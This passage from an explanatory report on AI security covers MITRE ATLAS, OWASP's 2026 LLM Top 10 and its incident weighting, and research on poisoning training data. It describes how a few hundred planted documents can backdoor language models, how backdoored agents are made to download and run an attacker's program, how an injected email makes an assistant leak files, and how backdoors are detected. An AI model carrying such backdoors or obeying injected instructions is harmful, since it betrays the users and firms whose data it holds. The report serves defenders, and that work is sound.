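Older entries account for some of the growth too. MITRE created AI Agent Tool Invocation in 2023 as "LLM Plugin Compromise" and later renamed it. Eleven of the 66 sub-techniques date from 2026, and all eleven belong to techniques from earlier years. MITRE created Cost Harvesting in 2021 and split it into three sub-techniques in March 2026. One of the three covers requests that need unusually heavy computation, and for it MITRE cites *Sponge Examples*, a paper from 2020. Between May and July 2026, MITRE changed "Publish Poisoned Datasets" from a technique to a sub-technique of "Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts". MITRE has also copied long-established methods from ATT&CK, such as stealing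 passwords from a computer's memory, which it added in October 2025.

Some entries describe new opportunities for attackers. In 2021 few companies had agents that could install tools from public directories, so poisoned tools were hardly a threat. In March 2026 MITRE added the resale of access to AI services through commercial proxies, which it grades as realized. This technique likewise needed a market for such access. On balance, the rise from 66 techniques to 101 in eight months reflects new products and more detailed description more than new weaknesses.

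Zenity suggests that organisations judge their maturity partly by the percentage of relevant ATLAS techniques that their monitoring covers. MITRE split Cost Harvesting from one entry into four, which would have lowered the percentage for a firm with no defence against it, even though the firm's security had not changed. Monthly releases make such shifts more frequent.

Some contributors to ATLAS stand to gain if a threat looks serious. Cunningham and Dotter credit 16 organisations with helping a MITRE project that produced, updated or expanded more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Some of these organisations, including CrowdStrike and Fortinet, sell security products, while others, such as JPMorganChase and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare, mainly have to defend themselves. Vendors often see attacks first, so the catalogue would be worse without them.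 The grades partly guard against exaggeration, because a vendor can support a new entry with its own demonstration, but the entry can't be graded "realized" without a real attack.

### The overlap with ATT&CK

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", so an ATT&CK entry is in itself some evidence that attackers behave that way, whereas an ATLAS entry may be based only on a laboratory result. ATT&CK is also the larger catalogue, and its October 2026 release has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company systems alone (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

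That release expanded ATT&CK's coverage of AI by adding techniques that MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled". It also added a record of a breach of Mexican government infrastructure in which AI helped the attackers, as it did in SesameOp. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) summarises MITRE's approach as recording behaviour instead of tools because AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions. For example, a fraudulent email is still phishing if a language model wrote it.

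ATLAS covers attackers who use AI as well as those who target it, with entries on deepfakes and on using language models for phishing. It therefore overlaps with ATT&CK, and the same event can appear in both. If someone logs in to the engineering firm's assistant with a stolen password, an analyst could record it as Valid Accounts in either catalogue. If it is recorded in both, adding up the records would count one break-in twice. ATLAS entries often include the matching ATT&CK number, which lets the analyst merge the duplicates.

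ATLAS's links to ATT&CK are not always up to date. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic in two. SCYTHE, a security company, reports that the old number, TA0005, now belongs to a tactic called Stealth, while techniques for disabling defences moved to a new tactic, Defense Impairment. The July release of ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic, linked to TA0005. The same ATT&CK update made Impersonation a sub-technique of Social Engineering, but it remained a full technique in ATLAS. A company that automates its reports across both catalogues must correct for these differences by hand or accept some errors.

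Most firms with an AI assistant will still need both ATT&CK and ATLAS. ATT&CK has far more detail on the stolen password and on what an intruder does next inside the network, while ATLAS covers the steps that pass through the model. MITRE has adapted ATT&CK's Navigator, a web application for marking up the matrix, to work with ATLAS, so a team that already uses one can learn the other quickly. For the engineering firm, it probably makes sense to start with the ATT&CK techniques that attackers are known to use against similar companies, then add the ATLAS techniques that its assistant's mail tool and document store make possible, including those graded only as demonstrated.

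## OWASP's 2026 list and its test against incidents

ATLAS grades a technique as realized whether it has happened once or a thousand times, so a firm with a single security engineer can't use the grade to decide what to fix first. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranked list of risks for such firms, the Top 10 for LLM Applications ("LLM" stands for large language model). For the August 2026 edition, it compared practitioners' opinions with thousands of incident records for the first time. Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but it would not have made the top ten based on the incident records alone.

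### What a Top 10 is for

OWASP's original Top 10 covers web applications, and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes the newer list as its equivalent for software built on language models. Each entry in the newer list explains a risk, gives attack scenarios and recommends defences. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told the security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the list first appeared three years ago.

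Development teams use the list to set priorities. Security testers label their findings with its identifiers, such as LLM01:2026, according to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*. An appendix to the list links each entry to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE, the public list of weakness types, so a compliance officer can connect a tester's finding to whichever scheme the company already follows. OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new edition in 48 hours.

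The year in an identifier matters because LLM03 refers to supply chain risks in the 2025 edition and excessive agency in the 2026 edition. Eric (2026) noted in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, an article on a Taiwanese IT forum, that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August. The 2026 edition was on a separate page dated 3 August.

### The ten entries

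The definitions in this table condense those given by Eric and by Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

| 2026 rank | Entry | What goes wrong | 2025 rank | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 | None |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Personal data, trade secrets or passwords get out through the model's output or training data | 2 | None |
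| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires, so a bad output causes a damaging action | 6 | Up 3 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or software package from outside is unsafe | 3 | Down 1 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data behind a model or its search system, perhaps to plant a backdoor | 4 | Down 1 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Nothing limits how much computing a user can consume, which allows outages, huge bills and model copying | 10 | Up 4 |
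| 7 | Misinformation | People or other programs believe false output and act on it | 9 | Up 2 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users recover instructions or tool descriptions that the developer meant to hide | 7 | Down 1 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search system behind retrieval shows people documents they have no right to see, or returns planted ones | 8 | Down 1 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software runs or displays the model's output without checking it | 5 | Down 5 |

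An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, so that a search system can find passages on similar subjects. In 2025, OWASP called hidden context exposure "system prompt leakage". It has since widened the category to cover everything in the context window that the user can't see, and it advises developers to assume that users will discover all of it.

OWASP's prompt injection entry is broader than the attack class of the same name because it also covers injections that a legitimate user causes by accident, without an attacker.

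Unbounded consumption rose further on the list than excessive agency, although Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells application security testing, calls excessive agency the biggest climb. Agents help explain both moves. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, each of which may cost money. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, reports that the wording of the excessive agency entry hardly changed and concludes that a danger specialists already expected had begun to appear in practice.

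Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the new third place. He argued to ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could leave a firm less secure. This may be true of an agent that maintains software, but it is a weak argument for letting the engineering firm's assistant email strangers, because that assistant does no repair work.

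A risk can fall in rank without shrinking. Improper output handling dropped to last place even though OWASP expanded the entry to cover new cases, such as chat programs that automatically load links in an answer. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP tool called DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell only because those above it had become more urgent.

The entries also overlap, because some are causes and others are consequences. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 edition that arranges them in rings, with routes of attack on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and impacts at the centre. When the malicious email makes the firm's assistant send out a contract, prompt injection is the route, excessive agency is the amplifier and sensitive information disclosure is the impact. This one event fits three entries, which makes it difficult to count.

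### Three-quarters vote, one-quarter incidents

Every earlier edition relied on the judgement of practitioners. Wilson told ReversingLabs that for 2026 the project gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The team then built classifiers, programs that read each record and assign it to a category. Of the records, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The other 1,075, or about 14%, did not count toward the ranking.

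The community vote made up three-quarters of each entry's weight, and the incident data made up the other quarter. The project leaders gave the vote more weight because they did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They said a quarter was enough for the data to move an entry by a tier where it differed greatly from the vote.

The scores below are invented to show how an entry can stay first with few recorded incidents. Each entry gets up to 100 points from the vote and up to 100 from the incident records.

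| Entry | Vote | Incidents | Total at 75/25 | Total at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 5 | 76.25 | 52.5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 | 90 | 75 | 80 |
| Excessive agency | 65 | 80 | 68.75 | 72.5 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 95 | 38.75 | 57.5 |
| Improper output handling | 35 | 20 | 31.25 | 27.5 |

Under OWASP's weights, prompt injection narrowly ranks first. Misinformation ranks above improper output handling despite getting fewer votes, but no higher than fourth. With equal weights, prompt injection would drop to fourth, below misinformation.

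An entry with fewer incidents than a rival still ranks higher if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in incidents. In the example, prompt injection leads disclosure by 30 points in the vote and trails it by 85 in incidents. A third of 85 is about 28, so prompt injection stays narrowly ahead.

The result therefore depends on how the scores are built as well as on the weights. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of ranks, prompt injection, which was first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents, would have averaged at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If that means it was second in both, its average would have been 2, putting it first. Prompt injection must have stayed on top because of a large margin in the vote, a different scoring rule or some further judgement. Checking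 the ranking would require the formula, the counts for each entry and an accuracy figure for the classifiers, but neither Invicti nor ReversingLabs gives any of these.

The vote may be biased too. Wilson is also chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company, and OWASP lists several security vendors among the project's sponsors. As with ATLAS, some contributors stand to gain if a threat looks serious, so it's worth checking opinion against incidents, even if the check is imperfect.

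### Does defence explain the low count?

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes the report: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and states that the low count means the defences are working.

The count alone cannot show that, because it would be the same if attackers had rarely tried. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with OWASP's view of the defences. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are improving at detecting them. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June. Models still process instructions and data in the same context window, so attackers can manipulate them.

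A better version of the argument is that defenders limit the damage. The firm's assistant might obey the malicious email and try to send the contract, but fail because the mail tool rejects unknown addresses. Nobody would report that as an incident. OWASP recommends limiting the damage in this way. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Wilson's advice, which includes read-only tools and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

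But these limits should also reduce incidents involving excessive agency. Those incidents were apparently common, since Invicti and Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, both single out excessive agency as a risk where the data clearly supported the vote. Perhaps few firms have good limits in place, or some of the recorded agency failures began with an injection that nobody identified. Either way, successful defence can't be the whole explanation.

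### Other reasons for a low count

A firm may notice that a contract has leaked without learning that hidden text in an email caused the leak. Even if it finds out, it may have no duty to tell anyone. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to report a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. Constantin points out that the act covers products, not how a company deploys an agent. If the firm gave its own assistant too much access to email, there might be no faulty product to report. The duty also began after OWASP published the list, so it could not have improved the 2026 data.

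Gaps like these affect every entry, so they explain the result only if they hide injections more than other failures, which they probably do. Anyone who knows the subject can spot a false answer, but the only trace of an injection may be in a context window that the firm didn't save.

Which OWASP entries look common depends partly on the mix of vulnerability databases and AI-harm databases used to test the list. Vulnerability databases list flaws in particular products, sometimes before anyone has exploited them, and their rules may exclude some AI flaws. AI-harm databases list bad outcomes, many of which have no attacker.

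A public dataset called *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026) shows how much the definition of an incident matters. In June 2026 it had 7,725 entries, close to the size of OWASP's collection, though the two are not necessarily the same. It includes real attacks, but also published vulnerabilities, researchers' demonstrations and the individual tests in Garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses. If Garak's developers add ten injection tests, the number of "incidents" could rise by ten without any new attacks. Anyone using the dataset to measure real attacks would first have to filter the entries by category.

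Neither collection has a denominator, a known number of systems in which the incidents could have occurred, so a count of public incidents can rise simply because more companies have installed chatbots. OWASP had a denominator for its 2021 list of web risks, so it could calculate how common a flaw was among the applications tested. According to a copy of the text of *OWASP Top 10 A03:2021*, testers had checked 94% of the applications in the data for some form of injection, and the average incidence rate was 3%.

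Some prompt injections may have been misclassified, because the label describes a cause and incident reports often describe only the outcome. If a record says that an assistant exposed customer files, a classifier may reasonably file it under disclosure. If 300 of the 6,639 records had begun with an injection and the classifiers had filed half of those under other entries, prompt injection would have lost 150 records, perhaps enough to lower its rank. Discarding 1,075 records may have made the undercount worse, because recognising an injection requires detail about the input.

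MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) addresses a similar problem. It compares a language model's classification of ten incident reports with the consensus of human experts, and describes this work as a pilot for a larger study. Ten reports are enough to reveal confusing categories but far too few to estimate an error rate. OWASP's categories differ from MIT's, so OWASP's classifiers would need their own test.

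These explanations can all be partly true, and different data would be needed to test each one.

| Possible explanation | Data that would test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Defences prevent harm | Logs of attempted injections, including failures, from firms with strong and weak defences | Attempts are common everywhere, but weakly defended firms suffer much more harm |
| Few attackers try | Records from undefended decoy assistants that read public mailboxes | Few malicious instructions arrive |
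| Victims do not notice or report attacks | Investigations of randomly chosen firms that save full context windows | Investigators find injections that are missing from public databases |
| The choice of databases hides them | Separate counts for each source database | The ranking changes sharply when analysts leave out one source |
| Classifiers file them elsewhere | Independent expert labels for a random sample, with several labels allowed per record | Experts find injections among records filed under other entries |

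OWASP could run the last two checks with the records it already has. These should come first, because a classification error would change the count that the other explanations are meant to account for. The remaining checks require private logs or new experiments.

OWASP's method probably doesn't fully explain the shortage of confirmed cases, since MITRE still graded indirect prompt injection as "demonstrated" rather than "realized" in July 2026. Prompt injection can deserve a high priority because researchers have shown it works on realistic systems and the possible damage is serious. But its first place on OWASP's list reflects expert judgement more than a record of frequent attacks.

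### The boundary with the agentic list

In December 2025, OWASP published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, separate from its LLM list, with identifiers from ASI01 to ASI10. Invicti says the LLM list covers models that are components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that are actors, which can call tools, carry memory between sessions and cause further events in other systems. *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s* (Utter, 2026) instead assigns the LLM list to the "model layer" and the agentic list to the "execution layer".

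Neither version gives a clean division. The engineering firm's assistant mostly answers questions, as a component would, but it becomes an actor when it sends an email. Excessive agency is on the LLM list even though it concerns what a model can do with tools. OWASP has also added material about agents to the prompt injection entry. In one example in the Japanese column, an outsider leaves text in a support ticket, and a user's assistant later follows it with that user's permissions.

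The overlap is harmless for a team using the lists as checklists, and OWASP includes cross-references for excessive agency and unbounded consumption. The firm should use both lists, because adding one tool to a chatbot can move it across the boundary between them. However, the overlap is a problem for counting incidents, because an analyst who adds up totals from both lists could count the same leaked contract twice, as could happen with ATLAS and ATT&CK.

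### Misinformation without an attacker

Misinformation has the opposite pattern to prompt injection. Practitioners voted it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident records, and Invicti calls this the widest gap on the list. According to OWASP's report, a wrong answer becomes a wrong action when it drives a decision or a tool call, and this happens more often in the records than voters assumed. Invicti suggests that many teams still judge the risk by past uses of language models. It gives the hypothetical example of an engineer who spends three hours looking for a critical flaw that an assistant reported but that doesn't exist.

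The gap may have a simpler cause. Patel distinguishes what practitioners worry about from what has caused harm. A security specialist might know that chatbots often make mistakes and still vote for other entries, because preventing those mistakes is someone else's job. The incident data came partly from a database of AI harms, where ordinary errors are likely to be common. Counting incidents also ignores severity, so three wasted hours and the theft of a customer database would each count as one incident.

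Misinformation arguably should stay on the list, because it can do the same damage to integrity whether or not someone intended it. Some defences also work in both cases, such as checking a claim against an authoritative source before acting on it. According to Eric, OWASP treats misinformation as a failure of the whole system, not of careless users. A developer deciding whether to let a model approve payments needs to consider accidental errors as well as fraud.

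The argument against including misinformation is that a security ranking should help people decide where attackers are likely to succeed. NIST's taxonomy excludes accidental errors, and Lin and colleagues would class them as safety problems. But removing misinformation would not rid the list of accidental failures, because OWASP's definition of excessive agency includes damage from ambiguous outputs, and an agent stuck in a loop can exhaust a budget without any attacker.

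It would be better to keep the entry and have the classifiers record whether each incident involved an attacker, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the options. OWASP could then publish one ranking for all failures and another for attacks. "Unknown" would probably be common. If the firm's assistant misreports a contract clause and the firm pays too much, the model may have made a mistake or the supplier may have planted a false document. A report that mentions only the wrong payment could count as misinformation in either case.

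## Training data: poisoning with a few hundred documents

OWASP ranks data and model poisoning fifth on its 2026 list, and NIST considers the attack difficult because the attacker needs some control over training. Larger datasets make the attack harder if the attacker has to supply a fixed share of the training data, but they offer little protection if a fixed number of documents is enough. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor in every size of model they trained. Most of the team came from Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

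### Backdoors, targeted poisoning and general degradation

With a backdoor, the engineering firm's assistant might work normally for months, then produce nonsense when a document contains the trigger phrase. Targeted poisoning needs no trigger, so the assistant might favour one brand of pump no matter who asks. General degradation makes the model worse overall. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, describes attackers who swap the labels in a classifier's training data.

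Standard performance tests will probably reveal general degradation, and they may reveal targeted poisoning if they cover the affected subject. They usually miss a backdoor because the test questions don't contain the trigger.

### The 72 models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using a computing budget efficiently, so the training sets ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

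The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a fairly harmless behavior that researchers can measure during pre-training. A backdoor that made a model answer forbidden questions would be harder to study, because a model that has only been pre-trained hasn't yet learned to refuse them.

To measure success, the team gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is. If a model typically gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, and random text scores far higher. The team counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The figures below are for models trained on the usual amount of data and are approximate readings from Anthropic's published charts.

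| Poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity at the end of training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | No lasting rise | Failed at every size |
| 250 | 240 in the smallest model, 400 to 520 in the others | Worked at every size |
| 500 | 355 to 460 | Worked at every size |

The threshold therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents. It may fall slightly as models grow. In the charts, the two largest models start producing gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after about 150 to 250.

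### A fixed share or a fixed number

The number of documents an attacker must plant grows with the training set if the attack requires a fixed share of the data, but not if it requires a fixed number of documents. To poison a share s of the data, the attacker must plant s × D / L documents, where D is the number of tokens in the training set and L is the number in each poisoned document, so doubling the dataset doubles the number of documents needed.

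The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training set. The table shows how many documents an attacker would need if that share had to stay the same.

| Training set | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a fixed share | Documents needed at a fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | 0.0035% | 250 | 250 |
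| 40 billion (2 billion) | 0.001% | 833 | 250 |
| 140 billion (7 billion) | 0.0003% | 2,917 | 250 |
| 260 billion (13 billion) | 0.00016% | 5,417 | 250 |
| 11 trillion (520 billion) | 0.000004% | 229,167 | 250 |

The attack with 250 documents worked at least as well on the 13-billion-parameter model as on the smallest one. If success depended on the share of poisoned data, the larger model would have needed more than 20 times as many documents, and the attack should have failed. The last row uses the estimate that NIST cites for a very large model, and it extrapolates both hypotheses far beyond what the team tested. If every document takes the attacker the same effort, poisoning the largest model takes about 900 times as much effort as poisoning the smallest when the required share is fixed, but the same effort when the required number is fixed. A larger dataset also gives the attacker more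 places to plant those documents.

Smaller experiments supported the finding that an attack needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, the number of poisoned examples still predicted success. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to do the same. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

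However, the number of examples needed also depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. When the team cut the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value in the GPT-3.5 experiment, the number rose from 20 to 90.

### Larger models and more harmful behaviour

The largest model in the main experiment had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems have. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety training than to make a model produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise states that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

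It was also unclear whether such backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In Souly's tests, further training on about 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the language-switching backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. But those examples directly countered the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know what the attacker had planted might not choose examples that worked as well.

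A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a more dangerous backdoor could survive later training on clean data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, poisoning only the pre-training data, and turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

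When 0.1% of the pre-training data was poisoned and the trigger was ordinary text in the user's own request, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The middle-sized agent did so on 51.9% of prompts and the smallest on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string, the rate for the largest agent was only 10.5%. After pre-training, the poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on standard benchmarks, so those benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning.

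This is strong evidence that poisoning can affect an agent's actions, but the attack took far more than a few hundred documents. A 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 20.0% in a matching run at the full dose. Hu and colleagues also gave all three models the same amount of data, so their comparison of model sizes can't show whether success depends on the share of poisoned documents or the number.

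### Conflicting results from 2026

One small-scale replication agrees with Souly. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) used poisoning to make models leak their fine-tuning data. A hundred poisoned examples stayed about equally effective as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. They fine-tuned models to develop a hidden liking for a subject such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. The poisoning worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, which is twice the number but the same 40% share.

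*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers, each in reply to a user with a particular name. Another copy of the model had written the lists under an instruction to answer everything in German, though none of them contained a German word. After fine-tuning on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that contained the name. Their explanation is that when every example contains the trigger, in this case the name, the model has no basis for linking the behaviour to the trigger rather than to the task, and that clean examples of the same task provide one.

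Whether the attack uses a trigger may explain much of the disagreement. A rare trigger hardly ever appears in clean data, so adding more clean data does little to train the response away. A general bias in favor of a country has no trigger, so every neutral answer in the training set weakens it. If so, the number of poisoned documents matters most for backdoors, and their share of the training data matters more for other kinds of poisoning. Consistent with this, Clarke's German effect disappeared when the researchers removed the trigger. A proper test would vary the number and the share separately, with and without a trigger, in otherwise identical models.

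Work on general degradation also suggests that damage depends on the poisoned share of the training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with clean ones of the same design and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. They found that Δ roughly followed the formula Δ ≈ C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted numbers that change with model size and training time. If a were 1, adding clean data to cut the share to a twentieth of its original value would cut the damage by the same factor. An attacker who wants to degrade a model's general performance therefore needs more poisoned data as datasets grow.

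Poisoning a small share of the training data can still do harm on a narrow subject. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that made medical answers worse by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the tokens.

### Getting documents into a training set

Souly's team put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, whereas an outside attacker would have to get them past the people who collect the data. Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers is this difficulty of access, more than the number of documents they need.

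*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examined ten popular datasets and described two ways to poison them. One exploits datasets that are only lists of links, a weakness that NIST's taxonomy also covers. The other relies on sites such as Wikipedia that anyone can edit. A malicious edit may last only minutes, but it reaches the dataset if someone copies the site during that time. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), using the first method to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, would have cost about $60.

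Wikipedia makes up only a small part of a modern training set, so Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at public comments across the web. They estimated the chance that a planted comment would end up in training data by multiplying three figures:

- 3.4% of the pages in their sample had a comment section.
- 71.9% of comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
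- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text.

The product is about 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final dataset would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated tools. An attacker who needed the 229,167 documents in the last row of the earlier table would have to try more than 170 million.

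These estimates come from a simulation in which Graf and colleagues replaced comments in saved copies of pages. They posted nothing on live sites, where moderators and spam filters might have blocked the comments. They also used only one publicly available set of filters, and the leading companies may have stricter ones.

Poisoned text that reaches the dataset may not have a lasting effect either. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean data, the gap fell to 2.6 points. Larger models generally kept less of the bias, whereas Hu's backdoors were stronger in larger models. This is another reason not to treat poisoning as a single attack with a single success rate.

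### Evidence from real use

In 2023, researchers who studied web-scale datasets knew of no real poisoning attack on one. In 2026, Hu's and Graf's teams still based their case on experiments rather than a known victim. The documented incidents, such as the corruption of Tay, involve older systems that kept learning from the public, and MITRE applies its "realized" grade without distinguishing those systems from language models.

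Experiments and real incidents therefore both show that data poisoning works, but for large language models the public evidence comes from experiments. The lack of known victims is weak reassurance, because a backdoor gives no sign until someone uses the trigger. Even then, the owner might mistake the gibberish for an ordinary fault.

### Provenance records and filters

Provenance records show where each piece of training data came from and whether it has changed. As part of the 2023 study, researchers added integrity checks to the most popular tool for downloading web-scale datasets so developers could detect altered content. For sites that anyone can edit, they suggested copying pages in a random order, or waiting long enough for moderators to undo malicious edits.

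These measures can't detect text that was malicious from the start. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous comments, or removing comments altogether, but did not measure how well either would work. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also recommend removing duplicate documents, but in Graf's simulation, a duplicate filter did not change how many planted comments survived.

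Ordinary quality filters remove most documents with planted comments, but they remove documents with natural comments at nearly the same rate. In Graf's tests, 5.5% of documents with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of those with natural comments. The filters measured page quality and could not detect attacks.

Because the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as the clean dataset grows, a larger dataset no longer helps, and filtering becomes harder. If 100 documents are too few to plant a backdoor, a filter must remove 60% of the poisoned documents when 250 reach it, 96% when 2,500 do, and 99.6% when 25,000 do.

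Some poison may be impossible to recognise by reading it. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on their datasets, and none reliably stopped the attack. In one, a language model given a full description of the attack removed suspicious examples. In another, a model reworded every answer. Most of these datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, which few attackers could arrange, so the result is better evidence of the limits of filtering than of the likely threat. Rewording worked better in Graf's tests against crude poison such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies survived it.

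Clarke's results also show that developers who check data in batches can miss poisoning, because a batch can look harmless when they train a test model on it alone but produce a backdoor once they mix it with clean data.

### Testing a finished model

A developer can also look for a backdoor after training. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model's weights. It flagged 40 of 47 updates that contained a backdoor and 7 of 320 clean ones. Those rates are good, but real backdoors are presumably rare, so most alarms could still be false. If 10 in every 1,000 updates had a backdoor, the reviewing model would flag eight or nine of them and about 22 clean updates. It was also easy to mislead, flagging only one of the 47 when its instructions described the planted behaviour as intended.

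*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistical test that found every backdoor in the paper's own experiments. At first, the test also flagged two of six clean models because their training had used a lower learning rate. A correction removed both false alarms, but a developer who downloads a model may not know which training settings could cause others.

Both methods examine what fine-tuning changed. They are much less useful against poisoned pre-training data, because the backdoor would already be in the model before fine-tuning.

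Testers without access to the weights have to search for triggers by running the model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compared two methods on six models. Feeding each model's output back to it as the next input found a trigger in 2.16% of attempts, while repeating the same prompt found one in 0.83%. In one of the six models, neither method found a trigger. Draganov and colleagues found that automated interviews with a model sometimes exposed their attack, but less often when the attack depended on a trigger.

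Since developers can't guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect. The engineering firm can do this even if it rents its model and never sees the training data. The limits on its mail tool that help against a malicious email would also help against a poisoned model.

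## Retrieval data: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

An attacker who can't get text into a model's training data may still be able to get it into the documents the model reads while answering questions. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software, draws on a company's emails and files. In January 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, found that one email from a stranger could make Copilot leak that material. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711 in the public list of vulnerabilities).

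### How a passage reaches the context window

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) divides a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation into a store of texts, a retriever that searches it, and a language model. These three components work together in four steps.

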